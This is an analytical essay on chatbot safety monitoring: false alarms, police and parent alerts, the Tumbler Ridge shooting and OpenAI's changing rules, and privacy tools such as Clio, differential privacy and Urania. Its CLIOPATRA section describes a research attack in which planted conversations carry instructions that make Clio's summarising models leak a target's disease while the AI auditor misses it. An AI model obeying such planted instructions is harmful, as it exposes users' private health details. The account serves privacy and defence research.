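Acting on a person requires far more certainty than estimating how many people are affected. In the earlier example, only about 6% of the flags for psychosis or mania were correct. A builder can adjust a total for that error rate, but it can't tell from a flag alone whether that particular person was flagged correctly. If it sent the police to everyone the classifier flagged, about 94 of every 100 visits would be to people who had shown no such signs.

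Work on improving the chatbot also intrudes on users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these chats can include sensitive personal information. In principle, those readers don't need to know who wrote a prompt, and the writer faces no consequences. But a researcher reading a sample may come across someone who seems about to kill themselves. The builder should decide beforehand whether anyone may then trace the conversation to an account.

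### The possible responses

The table lists the responses roughly in order of intrusiveness.

| Response | Who finds out | What a false alarm costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replies more carefully | Nobody | A stiff or less useful answer |
| A safer model takes over | Nobody | An unexplained change of tone |
| The chatbot shows crisis information | The user | An irrelevant phone number, perhaps a feeling of being brushed off |
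| A person reviews the conversation | A reviewer | A stranger reads something private |
| The company alerts a parent or trusted contact | Someone close to the user | The exposure of a secret, possibly to the person the user fears |
| The company suspends the account | The user | Loss of the service |
| The company reports the user to the police | The police | A frightening or dangerous visit |

Parts of this order are debatable. For example, suspending a user reveals nothing to outsiders, but it may cut a lonely person off from what he regards as his only friend.

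The mildest responses need no human involvement. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and reply with empathy. ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the UK, and to an online directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) also describes a router, software that redirects sensitive conversations in real time. Many false alarms are acceptable with responses this mild. If 16 of 17 people who see a helpline number don't need it, most of those 16 lose only a few seconds.

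In October 2026, OpenAI announced a stronger automatic response. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone. If it ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may pause the account. False alarms matter more with this response. People with one form of obsessive-compulsive disorder are horrified by unwanted thoughts of hurting others and may repeatedly ask for reassurance that they are not dangerous. Ending the chat could seem to confirm their fear. OpenAI should test the feature on conversations like these before relying on it.

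Anthropic requires human review earlier, at least for the suspicious clusters that Clio finds. Some of its other safeguards act automatically in real time.

### Remembering earlier warning signs

Someone might tell ChatGPT on Monday that they want to die, then start a new chat on Thursday and ask an ordinary question about a medicine. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced short notes called safety summaries for such cases. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when its software should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation might matter, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

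OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually. It reported how much the rate of safe replies improved:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The gains within one conversation probably come from new training, since the notes carry information between conversations. The starting rates are unpublished, but if the 52% is a relative increase, the rate of safe replies can't have started above about 66%, because it can't have ended above 100%, which would mean that at least a third of the replies in that test fell short before the update.

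Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contained a small error, or that about one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect. OpenAI presents the notes only as a way to improve replies. A wrong note does limited damage if it only makes ChatGPT more careful, but it would be a poor basis for a report to the police.

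In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. But as with A/B tests, an average can hide a few people who fare worse. For instance, a crime writer's murder plot might produce a note that makes ChatGPT evasive in later conversations about the same book.

### The people who read flagged conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains what happens after software flags possible violence. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, or find that the user broke the rules. If OpenAI bans the user, it can also ban their other accounts, and the user can appeal.

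Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Human review removes many false alarms, but for something as rare as a planned attack it may still leave hundreds. If one of 10,000 flagged users is planning an attack and reviewers clear 95% of the others, about 500 harmless people will still be under suspicion. Investigators then have to tell them apart from the attacker, largely by reading what they typed.

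It also has to do so quickly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. One woman, Sarah, felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. In August 2025, OpenAI called the team that reviews threats to others "small". When it described the process in April 2026, it said that reviewers work under privacy and security safeguards, but did not say how many reviewers there are or how long a flagged conversation waits.

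A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose a team can assess 3,000 cases a week but receives 3,300. After ten weeks it will be 3,000 cases behind. If it works in order of arrival, a new case will then wait a week, which is too long when somebody is in immediate danger.

The team could read the cases with the highest classifier scores first, but it might never reach the lowest-scoring ones, which could include people in serious danger who write in a language the classifier handles badly. The company could instead raise the classifier's threshold until reviewers can read every flagged conversation, but then the staffing budget would partly determine how dangerous a conversation has to look before a person reads it.

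### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, and then died by suicide. According to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026), the victims were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old brother, who died at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Another 25 people were wounded, according to a letter from members of the US Congress published by the Office of Rep. Foushee.

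OpenAI had banned the shooter's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 for discussions of gun violence. According to the congressional letter, an automated system had flagged messages. OpenAI did not tell the police. The shooter later used a second account, which also contained extensive violent material, according to Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed much of the ChatGPT history. Follman told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI had not answered when he asked whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

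What happened inside the company is less certain. According to Vennavally-Rao, The Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff wanted OpenAI to alert the police after the ban, but the company decided against it. In a passage from their lawsuits quoted by Mother Jones (2026), victims go further, alleging that OpenAI "knew the Shooter was planning the attack" and consciously decided not to warn the authorities.

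Later lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies these claims, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The allegations differ importantly from the Journal's report. Staff could have found the conversations alarming enough to report without knowing of any particular plan.

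In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. Days later, the company published an explanation of how it handles threats of violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that the explanation did not mention Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has also said that under its new referral rules, it would report the first account if it discovered that account today.

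Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, which happened in February, about eight months after the ban. The police would have needed grounds to act on the conversations, and whatever they did would have had to still be effective in February.

The case also shows that banning a dangerous user can make them harder to monitor. The ban alerts the user that the company has noticed something, and OpenAI can no longer follow what they write unless it recognises them on a new account. OpenAI says it has since improved its detection of people who repeatedly break its rules.

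### How OpenAI's rules changed

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. In September, OpenAI announced stricter rules for minors. Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* reports that OpenAI said it would try to reach the parents of a minor who showed signs of distress, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

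| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| April 2026 | OpenAI states that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others, and describes its criteria as flexible |
| May 2026 | Safety summaries carry warning signs from one conversation to another |
| July 2026 | Parents with linked accounts get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence |
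| October 2026 | OpenAI announces automatic endings of chats and temporary pauses of accounts |

The flexible criteria may be the most important of these changes. Under OpenAI's April 2026 rules, a case can qualify for a police report even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. People planning an attack may well leave out at least one of these. But a looser standard will also catch more people who are only angry or fantasising.

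OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, about one for every five million weekly users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. Readers therefore can't tell how many referrals stopped an attack, or whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data from the second half of 2026.

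The authorities ask OpenAI for information less often in emergencies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 10 in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in one of them.

Reports of child sexual exploitation are far more common. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report this material when they find it, and software can recognise known images. Unlike an image of abuse, a violent conversation is usually not evidence of a crime in itself, so a reviewer has to predict what the person will do.

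### The case for reporting early

Supporters of a low threshold can argue that a mistaken report is usually less serious than a preventable death, and that the chatbot company may be the only one with any warning. A teenager's family may not notice the danger if he confides only in a chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025, told ChatGPT, "You're my only friend, to be honest." PolitiFact quotes this from transcripts his family provided. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let his brother see.

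A user may be both a victim of the chatbot's influence and a danger to others. Futurism describes a man who regarded ChatGPT as his "best friend" and believed his elderly mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. In such a case, an early warning might protect both people.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 after reports that the alleged gunmen in two shootings in the state had asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes, according to Fortune (2026). One of the shootings was at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says that after learning of that attack, it identified an account believed to belong to the suspect and gave the information to the police. It denies wrongdoing. The company also says that its models repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek real-world support. If so, encouragement alone was not enough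 to prevent the shootings.

These cases are a biased sample, because they became known through deaths. Many other people may have written similar things and hurt nobody. Without knowing how many did, no one can calculate how often an early report would have been right.

### The case for waiting

A police visit can be dangerous, particularly for someone who already believes the authorities are after him. The distressed man mentioned earlier, who thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, died in a confrontation with police, though his death is not evidence that company reports cause such confrontations.

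Users may also stop confiding in the chatbot if they think doing so could lead to a visit from the police. Some would turn to a friend or a doctor instead, but others might tell nobody. There is little evidence for this effect. The Reddit user who was "terrified" that old therapy-like chats would leak shows that the fear exists, but not how many people would stop confiding because of it.

To compare these risks with invented numbers, suppose that in one year a company reports 500 harmless people and one real attacker. Suppose also that reporting the attacker has a 50% chance of preventing six deaths, and that one in 10,000 visits to a harmless person ends in a death. On average, reporting then prevents three deaths and causes 0.05. The expected deaths would balance only if the company reported 30,000 harmless people for every attacker, but frightening that many people would be a serious harm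 in itself, and the police could hardly investigate them all.

Deterring people from seeking help could change the result. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 imply that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many users might not know that the policy covered only violence against others. If 1% of the 1.2 million, or 12,000 people, stopped confiding in ChatGPT because they feared a report, and one in 4,000 of those people died as a result, the three deaths would be enough to cancel the benefit.

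The dispute therefore depends heavily on how many people would stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, and whether talking to it was helping them. A builder could get some evidence by introducing a reporting policy in different countries at different times and checking whether users in each country became less likely to mention such thoughts after it began. The logs would not show what happened to those who stopped, so the builder would also need surveys or health records.

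On the present evidence, a fairly low threshold for reporting to the police is easier to defend for threats against other people than for suicide. The potential victims of an attack haven't agreed to the risk, and often only the police can protect them. With suicide, the person a report might help would also suffer most of the harm from a mistake, and so many users show signs of suicidal thinking that routine reports could overwhelm the police. A crisis service or someone the user trusts will often be a better first contact.

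### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

OpenAI does not give parents access to their teenager's conversations. If its software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, it may alert a parent with a linked account by email, text message or phone notification. The alert includes only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. The tests of teenage accounts showed that these alerts can fail or arrive late.

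An alert can also reach the wrong person. A teenager may be in distress because a parent is violent, or because he is gay and afraid of his family's reaction. Even a message that quotes nothing from the conversation may lead the parent to search the teenager's phone. Before sending anything, reviewers should check whether the teenager has described a parent as a threat. If he has, it would be safer to alert a child protection or crisis service instead.

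Adults could avoid some of these problems by choosing their own contact. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let adult users name someone for the company to notify when the user might need support, and in April it still described the feature as coming soon. Users would know in advance who might hear from the company, and could pick a friend rather than a relative.

The people who most need such a contact may be the hardest to help this way. A very isolated user may have nobody to name. Someone who becomes paranoid may come to suspect their contact and remove them. For example, if the man who feared his mother had named her as his contact, he might have removed her. The company could wait a few days before a removal took effect, if the user had agreed to this delay while well.

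## Can conversations be analysed without exposing the people in them?

Most protections for the people in conversation logs hide details that only a few of them share, but finding a harm to a small group requires many of the same details. For example, an analysis that leaves out every topic raised by fewer than 50 users can't be used to single out the one person in a small town who asked about a rare disease. It would also miss a chatbot giving dangerous advice to 40 people with that disease. Anthropic sets a minimum to protect privacy, explaining that rare topics "might be specific to individuals".

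The protections also guard against different people. Deleting a log keeps it from everyone, including thieves and courts, while restricting access keeps it from most of the company's staff. Adding noise to published figures protects against readers who try to work out what a particular person wrote, but it doesn't protect the logs.

### What the logs reveal

*Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, looked for personal details in 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Users had created public links to these conversations, and search engines had indexed them. Software found details that posed a privacy risk in 8,131 of them, or 8%. Identifiers such as names accounted for 49% of these and locations for 40%. Financial details, health details, and passwords or access tokens made up 3% or 4% each.

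Conversations of more than 15,000 characters carried a risk 2.5 times as often as short ones, and in longer conversations 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. The researchers suggest that people may become less careful as a conversation goes on. The long conversations in which delusions and dependence tend to develop are therefore among those that reveal the most about users.

The 8% is a rough figure, because the software matched expert annotators only 77.5% of the time. It may be too low for private logs, since people who share a link may pick their less personal conversations. The researchers also did not treat religion, race, politics or sexual orientation as separate categories, because people usually reveal them indirectly. Using a different definition, Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% of 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations contained details that could identify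 a person, a small group or an organisation. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would handle about 10 million of these daily.

### Collecting less, deleting early and removing names

A builder can limit what could be exposed by analysing only a sample of conversations and recording no more about each one than the analysis requires. Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations, works mostly from short summaries, and in 2024 it did not support analysis by location. Leaving out location makes people harder to identify, but an analyst then can't see that a harm occurs mainly in one country, for example because the chatbot recommends a helpline there that has closed.

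Deleting conversations early removes the first signs of harms that build up over months and makes unforeseen harms harder to study. If somebody identifies a new harm in June, after the builder has deleted January's conversations, nobody can count how often it occurred in January. The builder could delete the text but keep a few figures for each account, such as the weekly number of replies in which the chatbot claimed to be conscious. These figures would preserve the history of known harms, but not of harms that nobody had identified when the text was deleted.

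Removing names does not always hide who people are. Software can find most email addresses and phone numbers because they have a predictable format, but a midwife who keeps bees on a small island is recognisable to her neighbours from those details alone. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had Claude Haiku 3, a small model that Clio has used, summarise 100 invented medical conversations under Clio's instruction to leave out identifying details. The person's gender remained in 53% of the summaries, the disease in 49%, symptoms in 27% and the age in 22%.

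Analysts need some of these details. A summary that leaves out the disease is of little use for finding bad medical advice, and analysts can't see that a harm falls mainly on teenagers if ages are removed.

A builder can instead analyse only the chatbot's replies, as the Microsoft team did when it counted risky behaviours. But replies often repeat what the user wrote. A reply such as "I'm sorry the divorce has been so hard on you and Tom" reveals a good deal about the user. If the reply repeats nothing, the analyst may not be able to tell whether the user belongs to the group at risk.

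Secure hardware can help stop staff or intruders from reading conversations during the analysis. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory stays encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't normally read it. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program, which lets an outsider check that it is the approved one. Researchers have broken several enclave designs, but enclaves still make snooping much harder. An enclave doesn't restrict what the approved program publishes, so a published summary could still contain someone's name. It also prevents the chatbot developer's staff from reading the original conversations to check whether an alarming result is real.

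### Clio's four layers

Clio's protection consists of four layers, which Anthropic applies when it uses the tool for research:

1. Anthropic instructs the model that summarises each conversation to leave out private information.
2. Software discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
3. Anthropic gives the model that names and describes each cluster the same instruction about private information.
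4. Another model, the auditor, reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues chose this approach because they found it hard to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy for free-form text. They reasoned that if one layer missed a detail, another would probably catch it. To test this, they had an AI auditor grade the material at several stages of an analysis of 5,000 conversations, on a scale from 1 (details that identify an individual) to 5 (nothing identifying). Scores of 3 or more counted as acceptable. A score of 3 means the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people.

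The share with a grade of 1 or 2 fell from about 10% of the raw conversations to about 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final cluster descriptions received a grade below 4. In an earlier test, the auditor judged about 98% of 1,237 descriptions correctly. The team had planted fictional private details in roughly half of them.

This is encouraging, but a cluster covers many conversations, so the last result rests on far fewer than 5,000 cases. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the team's cost estimate for Clio, there were only about 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, finding no private details in 50 descriptions would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. The result also depends on the auditor recognising what is private.

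### What a threshold deletes

The second layer, known as an aggregation threshold, deletes clusters that contain too few conversations. Suppose a harm occurs in 2,000 of 100 million conversations. A builder that analyses a random 1% of the 100 million will have about 20 cases. If the threshold is 50, the software will delete the cluster even if it has grouped the cases perfectly. The chance of the sample containing 50 or more cases is less than one in ten million.

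A threshold based on accounts can be stricter still. If the 2,000 conversations come from only 40 people, a minimum of 50 accounts will hide the harm even if the builder analyses all 100 million conversations. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI published only results that combined data from at least 100 users in one of its studies of ChatGPT use.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested whether descriptions of grouped conversations leak personal details. He generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries" (made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings) in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each one by quoting examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one. None leaked when Mehta set a minimum cluster size of 25 conversations and had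 software delete recognisable identifiers from the descriptions.

The experiment first tests a worst case, quoting users directly, which is an obvious way to leak their details and which Clio doesn't do. The second test is an easy one because the deletion software had patterns for the planted strings. Mehta also didn't test the two defences separately, so the deletion software might have stopped every leak without a threshold.

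The threshold's drawback is clearer. It cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%. But the remaining clusters still held 1,699 of the 1,835 planted strings, which suggests that the 22 deleted clusters contained only about 7% of the conversations. A builder that counted only the lost conversations would think the loss minor and overlook how many topics had been removed.

### Getting the small group back

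The builder in the example could analyse 3.2 million conversations instead of one million. That sample would contain about 64 cases, giving the builder a better than 95% chance of reaching the threshold of 50, provided the software grouped nearly all the cases together.

Privacy is weaker because software processes more than three times as many people's conversations, and random sampling protects each of them less. In a 1% sample, each conversation has a 99% chance of being left out, so even an outsider who knows that someone uses the chatbot can't assume that the results include them. That uncertainty disappears when the builder analyses every conversation.

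For a targeted search, Clio can first screen each conversation with a yes-or-no question, such as whether it relates to US politics, and then cluster only the matches. Suppose a builder screens all 100 million conversations for medical emergencies, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The screening would keep 1,800 of the 2,000 cases, along with about 100,000 other conversations. The harm would then make up nearly 2% of the conversations being clustered, instead of 0.002%, and should easily pass a threshold of 50.

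Selecting conversations for signs of a particular harm can expose the people in them. Anyone who sees a list of accounts selected for signs of an eating disorder, for example, learns which users may have one, which a random sample would not reveal. The builder should therefore protect the list of selected accounts as carefully as the conversations, and delete it as soon as the analysis is finished.

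A third option is to apply the threshold to most staff but let a few see results below it. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, the research version gives employees no access to raw conversations. In safety investigations, Anthropic waives the threshold and skips the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

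This arrangement preserves the rare cases, but the privacy of the users in them depends on those staff being honest and careful, and on no court ordering the company to hand over the results. A builder could reduce the risk by having software report only that a small cluster looks dangerous and how many people it contains. Someone outside the monitoring team would then decide whether reviewers may open it. If the harm proves real, the people who count how often it occurs don't need to know whose conversations led to its discovery.

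### CLIOPATRA

A threshold of 50 accounts relies on those accounts belonging to 50 unrelated people. Annamalai and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker fills a cluster with their own conversations. They used a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. The attacker wanted to learn a particular person's disease and already knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker also knew how the system worked and which diseases were possible, and could add conversations to the data and read the published cluster descriptions.

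The planted conversations were similar enough to the target's to be grouped with it, and they contained instructions intended to make Clio's language models include the disease in the description. The researchers mixed 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, with 1,000 real ones from the public WildChat collection.

One version of the attack named a disease only when the description revealed one. On a copy of Clio built with Qwen models, it named a disease for 65% of the targets and was right 98% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, it named a disease for 17% of the targets and was right every time. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for only 23.5% of those same targets.

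The attack worked less often in larger datasets, where the planted conversations were less likely to be grouped with the target's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The diseases it named were still always correct.

The most worrying result is that the final layer, the AI auditor, missed serious leaks. Across the four families of models tested, 163 cluster descriptions revealed a target's disease. The auditor flagged none of them as a privacy violation and gave more than half its top grade. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that ages, genders and symptoms are common, but a combination of such details can identify one person. Tamkin and colleagues used the same kind of auditor in their test of 5,000 conversations, so that test could have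 missed similar leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but questioned whether the attack was feasible. It was already exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, Anthropic described planting conversations as possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what its researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in a random sample and get past automated and human review.

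Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify anyone from the clusters it was about to publish. They could not, but they did link one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software because the cluster's description had kept some distinctive wording. Anthropic responded that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

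Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test their attack. The specialists worked from finished clusters, whereas an attacker who was an outside researcher taking part in a study, or who knew one, might know the study's timing and design in advance. The criticism is fair, but random sampling is a stronger defence than the exchange suggests. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, it will miss the target's conversation 99.9% of the time, whatever the attacker plants. A builder that analyses every conversation to find rare harms gives up this defence.

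Raising the minimum also makes the original problem worse. With a threshold of 500, the builder in the example would have to analyse a quarter of all conversations for its data to include 500 cases on average. A higher threshold makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it if the attacker can create enough accounts.

Thresholds can fail without an attacker too. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company suppresses the high-frustration category as too small, readers can work out that it contains one conversation.

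### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of deduction by adding random noise to results before anyone publishes them. Let x be a dataset of conversations and x′ the same dataset with one conversation added or removed. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

Including any one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The factor is about 1.1 at an ε of 0.1 and about 2.7 at an ε of 1. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour's conversation is in the data, any result published with an ε of 1 can justify raising that estimate to about 23% at most. This limit holds whatever else the reader knows, which no threshold can guarantee.

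For a count, the usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Adding or removing one conversation changes a count by at most 1, so noise with the density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|) is enough. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. If a chatbot has harmed 30 people, each with one conversation in the data, the published figure will be between 27 and 33 about 95% of the time. A threshold of 50 would have hidden these people. The noise is also smaller than the expected week-to-week variation in such a count, which is about 5.

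Small groups become harder to detect when a builder publishes many counts because, under a rule called basic composition, the ε values of all the results add up. If the builder publishes 1,000 counts and one conversation could appear in all of them, each count can have an ε of only 0.001 to keep the total at 1. The noise in each count then has a standard deviation of about 1,400, which hides a group of 30. More advanced methods that allow a tiny probability of failure can reduce this to a little over 100, which would still hide the group.

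Counts over non-overlapping categories avoid this problem. If a classifier puts every conversation into exactly one of 1,000 categories, adding or removing a conversation changes only one count, by 1. Under a rule called parallel composition, the builder can therefore give each count the full ε of 1. A builder can also compromise by limiting how many categories one conversation may appear in.

| What the builder publishes, with a total ε of 1 | Standard deviation of the noise in each count | A group of 30 |
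|---|---|---|
| One count | 1.4 | Visible |
| 1,000 counts, any number of which may include the same conversation | About 1,400 | Lost |
| 1,000 counts, with each conversation in no more than five | About 7 | Borderline, since about one empty category in 800 would look as large |
| 1,000 counts, with each conversation in exactly one | 1.4 | Visible |

Differential privacy can be much better than a threshold at showing harms to small groups when the builder already knows what to count. Choosing the categories carefully helps. For instance, the builder could publish one table that sorts conversations by age band and harm together, with categories such as "under 18, dieting advice" and "18 to 64, dieting advice", instead of separate overlapping tables for age and harm.

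Differential privacy is designed to hide individuals, and it protects groups less. Measured by ε, the guarantee is 30 times weaker for the group of 30, which is why the group stays visible. This is useful for monitoring but could be a problem if the group is the congregation of one recognisable church. Anthropic counts revealing something sensitive about such a group as a privacy harm, even if nobody can tell which members it concerns.

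### Urania

An unforeseen harm has no category to count, so a builder needs a private way to discover categories. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built one at Google. Their system does roughly what Clio does, but it adds noise at each point where information about individual conversations could reach the published result:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding.
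2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters. Software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
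5. A language model writes a title and a description using only those keywords.

The last step needs no noise, because processing an already private result can't make it less private. The final model never receives a conversation, so a malicious one can't make it repeat someone's secrets. The five-keyword limit restricts how much one conversation can affect the counts. Because each conversation belongs to a single cluster, all the clusters can use the same ε for their keywords.

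The team tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and checked how many of the topics found by a simpler, non-private version of Clio it also covered. The totals below add up the ε values for the clusters, their sizes, the keyword counts and the list of keywords:

| Total ε | Largest change one conversation can make to the probability of a result | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|
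| No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| 17 | A factor of about 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | A factor of about 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | A factor of about 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | A factor of about 150 | 8% |

The guarantee also allows a small additional probability of failure. The loss is severe even where the formal protection is weak. As the team strengthened the protection, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Some of the noisy centres were so far from the data that no conversations were assigned to them.

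The first reduction in ε, which is the most informative about small groups, removed only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues think the private clustering may systematically exclude certain types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Conversations from small groups are an obvious candidate, because a few conversations can't shift a noisy cluster centre towards them.

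Using a fixed list of keywords loses further information. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system described the conversation's cluster as being about Russian language support, while Urania called it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The list may have had no keyword for Russian, and it is even less likely to have one for a harm that nobody foresaw. The team also tried building the list from the conversations themselves, but to protect privacy, they could keep only words that appeared in enough conversations.

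AI judges nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, suggest that limiting Urania to common keywords makes its descriptions more concise. But when a judge scored the two systems' descriptions separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4, so the judges were choosing between poor descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the vagueness would bother human readers more.

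The team tested Urania's privacy by having an attacker try to tell from the descriptions whether a dataset of 100 conversations included one sensitive conversation. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu describe this as significantly stronger protection, but with only 200 runs, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

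CLIOPATRA gives better evidence. Against Clio, every disease the attack named was correct. Against Urania with an ε of 25, only 15% to 51% were correct, depending on the model, partly because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the description. With an ε of 50, 58% to 100% were correct. An ε of 25 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee is close to meaningless, but the attacker still couldn't trust the results. Nobody has shown how well the attack works at the settings where Urania lost most of its topics.

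Newer methods may lose less information. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) compares one with a Urania-style system and grades the descriptions on how specific, insightful and faithful they are. But the grading also penalises descriptions that reveal details of rare records, so a method might score lower for revealing a harm to 30 people.

Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately, not everything a person has written. If someone has 50 conversations in the data, an ε of 1 for each could add up to 50 for that person. The builder can fix this by including only one conversation per user, but would then lose most of the evidence about the heaviest users and miss harms that develop over several conversations.

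## What must users be told, and what must authorities be told?

ChatGPT and Claude both let users stop the company from training future models on their conversations, but this setting does not stop safety monitoring. OpenAI's US policy, last updated in May 2026, lists "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" among the ways the company prevents fraud and misuse. Anthropic's opt-out also has exceptions. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, the version that took effect in July 2026, since replaced, did not let users opt out of training on conversations that Anthropic had flagged for safety review or that users had sent in as feedback.

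### What the terms say

| | ChatGPT for consumers | Claude for consumers | Business services |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company records | Messages, files, IP address, device, general location, times of use | Messages and replies, and face data in some identity checks | Messages and replies, unless the customer has a zero-retention agreement |
| How long it keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | At OpenAI, the customer largely decides, and most logs from rented models go after 30 days |
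| Who may read them | Some staff and contractors | A few authorised staff in safety investigations | Workspace administrators as well |
| What the user can refuse | Training | Training, with the exceptions above | OpenAI does not train on these chats unless the customer agrees |

The five-year retention period comes from Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), and *Anthropic Privacy Update* confirms that the older 30-day period still applies to users who refuse to let their data be used for training. If the company's analysts are also bound by these limits, they could study harms that develop over a year only among users who agreed to that use.

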